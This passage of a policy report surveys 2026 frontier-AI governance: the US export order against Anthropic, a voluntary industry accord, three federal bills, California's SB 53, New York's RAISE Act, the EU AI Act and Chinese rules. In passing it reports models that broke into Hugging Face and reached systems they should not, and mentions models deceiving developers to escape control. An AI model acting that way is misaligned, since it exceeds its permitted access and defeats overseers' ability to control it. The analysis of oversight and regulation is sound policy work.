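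It would be strange for a security programme to leave out open-weight models, because nobody can reverse their release. A 30-day test of a closed model has a modest downside by comparison. If nobody outside the government can use the model during the test, the delay uses up about a quarter of a four-month lead over open-weight developers. If vetted defenders have access during the test, it adds a month to their head start.

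Companies may have little real choice about taking part. On 26 June, the day Commerce partly relaxed its order against Anthropic, another American developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models only to a small group of trusted partners. It called this a "short-term step". It had already shown officials the models and told them which partners would get access.

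The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", which Congress never authorised. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) likewise say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

No statute requires a developer to wait for approval, and Trump's June order disclaims any mandatory licensing. A company could refuse to take part and release its model anyway, but it would risk what happened to Anthropic, which lost its two best models in one evening on legal grounds that no court had tested. The threat of such an order can deter companies even if the order would not survive a lawsuit. For the most capable closed models, release now seems to require the government's agreement in practice, at least while this administration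 remains willing to use its powers this way.

This arrangement has one advantage over a private promise, which is that a company can't abandon it simply because a rival has moved ahead. But it lacks most of what would make it a binding rule, such as published standards and a way to appeal. Officials can also use it to punish a company they dislike, or waive it for one they favour, and outsiders would have trouble telling when they had.

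### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a further set of voluntary standards. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that the president likened the standards to a constitution.

The accord covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that it includes protections against models getting into systems they should not reach, which was the main failure of the summer. In a speech for the occasion, the vice president said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive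 order and industry accord*).

The accord had no deadlines. These came from a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the first deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

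A company can meet every one of these deadlines without changing how it trains or releases a model. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies set the standards themselves. Companies were best at keeping the promises to the Biden White House that were easy to keep, and hiring an auditor is easy. Settling what the auditor will measure is harder. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her own firm sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

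The list of signatories also has gaps. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, although Amazon makes the open-weight model Ergo.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Legislators proposed much stronger measures later that autumn, and by early December Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

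| Bill | Who tests | Who could block a release | Status and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government, but without binding federal safety standards | No Republican has formally joined |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | The government, whose approval every covered release would need | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
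| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Draft text of 2 December; emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. It grew out of a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act, whose plan to override state laws drew heavy criticism. DLA Piper (2026) warned that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a shorter bill with two other members of each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It scaled its duties to the size of the developer and required independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin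 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

That version still overrode new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. Trahan's revision would let states go further. Obernolte has not formally joined it, but the two are still talking.

The Senate considered a different bargain in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had expected senators from both parties to introduce a bill within days. In December, Hashim and colleagues did not include the bill among the three they considered serious, none of which would override stronger state laws.

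The bills disagree most about who should do the testing. In a June review of an earlier proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that a requirement to pass a test before release is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. It thought government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier developers.

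The workload looks manageable. If five developers each released six major models a year and each test took 30 days, the agency would have 900 days of testing a year, or about two and a half tests under way at any time. Finding qualified testers is harder, because developers pay very well for the same skills.

#### The SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. A rule that applied only from public release would not have covered the models that broke into Hugging Face in July. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, which closely describes that break-in. It is less clear that they would be liable when a model did exactly what a criminal told it to do.

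The draft would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, set limits on how fast a company's models improve or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a given amount of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar in November as an agreement among companies, but a law would also bind American developers that did not want to join.

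The act's sponsors describe it as a minimum standard that states can exceed, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It is the only one of the three with a formal Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah.

The act's greatest weakness is the 18-month wait before most of its duties begin. If a closed model with a dangerous new ability appeared on the day the act became law, and open-weight models continued to follow by four to seven months, anyone could download a comparable model 11 to 14 months before those duties began. The emergency orders would be available throughout, but they are meant for serious and immediate dangers, and someone would have to recognise the danger in time.

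The three bills also have little time left, because this Congress ends on 3 January and any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again in the next one. The Democrats will control the new Congress, which should help, but Trump could still veto a bill.

Anthropic's position has been unclear. In June it said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were. Anthropic had recently received an unexplained order and has a legitimate interest in limiting the government's discretion, but the rules it proposed would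 also protect its sales.

### Binding rules already in place

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on those that also earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

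The emphasis on disclosure was deliberate. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it partly to the fight over SB 1047, an earlier California bill with stronger liability provisions that the governor vetoed in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus around published safety frameworks, in American states and elsewhere.

These laws are poorly suited to hacking. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the states count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or losses come from a single incident. In California, the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Criminals who used a model to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 small companies would do $2 billion in damage, but no single attack would come close to the threshold.

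The states' definition of a critical safety incident also mostly requires actual harm, such as an injury, although it includes cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. So a break-in that hurts nobody might go unreported.

SB 53's computing threshold also limits the law's reach. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 apparently fall below it, so the law's duties for each frontier model may not apply to them. Anthropic still publishes the kind of reports the law requires for frontier models, so this gap matters more for developers less willing to do so.

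#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and lets the European Commission add models below that level if they are capable enough. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The act exempts many open-weight models from some of its paperwork, but not the riskiest ones. It applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

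Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is a stronger power than any in the two state laws, and unlike the American export order, it comes with published criteria and a right to go to court. But a developer still does its own assessment and can release a model without the Commission's approval.

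#### China

China regulates AI services more tightly than model weights. Under measures in force since 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must follow content rules, and many services must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public there. They mainly govern what a chatbot may tell Chinese users, so they do little to stop someone abroad from downloading a model and using it to attack a hospital. China has discussed a general AI law since 2023 but has not passed one.

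Since 2021, China has also required companies that make network products to report any vulnerability in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. The Chinese state thus learns early of many flaws, including unpatched ones, and critics worry that its intelligence services use them. As AI finds more flaws, the ministry will receive more reports.

Chinese regulators could stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing a model's weights, which no American or European authority can do. Any agreement to use that power would need cooperation between the American and Chinese governments. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported at the start of October that Trump had turned down appeals for joint work, despite some progress at his September summit with President Xi.

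### Three models, seven instruments

The table compares what each instrument can do about three kinds of model: a closed model from an American company, an open-weight model from an American company, and a Chinese open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

| Instrument | US closed model | US open-weight model | Chinese open-weight model, already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order of June 2026 | Cut off within hours | Perhaps before publication, not after | No effect |
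| August framework | Government testing before release | Left out at first, according to reports | No effect |
| September accord | Auditors and internal controls at six companies | The same, if a signatory makes the model | No effect |
| Federal bills | Could block release; SAFE also covers internal use | Could block publication | Cannot recall copies |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Disclosure and incident reports | The same | Possible duties for the developer, but copies remain |
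| EU AI Act | Testing, incident reports, fines, withdrawal from the market | The same for the riskiest models | Duties and fines for the developer, but copies remain |
| Chinese rules | Apply only to services offered in China | The same | Could have stopped publication; copies remain |

Law adds the most for closed American models. It can bind a company that never volunteered, and the company can't drop a legal duty as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. An order also works after release, as the events of June showed, because the developer still controls the model. But the developers of these models have already shown the most restraint, so the immediate gain in safety may be small. It would be larger if competition later made them less careful.

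A law could make the greatest difference for American open-weight models, provided it applies before the weights are published. Amazon never signed the accord, and one decision by its managers could make a model's weights permanently public. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would each let the government prevent that.

Export law is a weaker tool for this purpose because US export rules generally do not cover technology that is already public. Using them to stop publication would also raise free-speech questions. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in the encryption case *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code. No court has settled whether model weights, which are long lists of numbers that people cannot read, have the same protection.

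Any such law also has to define which models it covers. A fixed test of capability, such as whether a model can build working exploits without help, would cover developers some months behind the frontier. A definition relative to the frontier or a threshold based on computing power might miss them. But more models would meet the fixed test every year, and Congress would eventually have to either raise the bar or regulate small companies and universities.

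### What remains after publication

Once people have downloaded the weights of a Chinese model, governments can still punish its misuse and restrict its further distribution. Using any model to break into a computer is already a crime, but investigators have to find the attacker, who may live in a country that will not help. Governments could order American sites such as Hugging Face to remove the weights, but that would mainly deter casual users, and defenders would lose access too.

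Rules for hosting companies look more promising for very large models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, so most users rent access from a company that could check its customers and watch for attacks. But GLM-5.3 is about a ninth of the size and better at building exploits. If the hardware needed shrinks in proportion, it would run on seven or eight chips, which fit in a single server. A criminal group can buy or rent one without telling anyone what it is for.

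The law can also require faster repairs, which protect users whichever model an attacker uses. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates for as long as they support a product. The act largely exempts volunteers who give their software away, and makes the companies that build products on it responsible for dealing with the flaws. Those companies can afford the work, but the act does not give volunteers any more time or money to review the patches the companies send.
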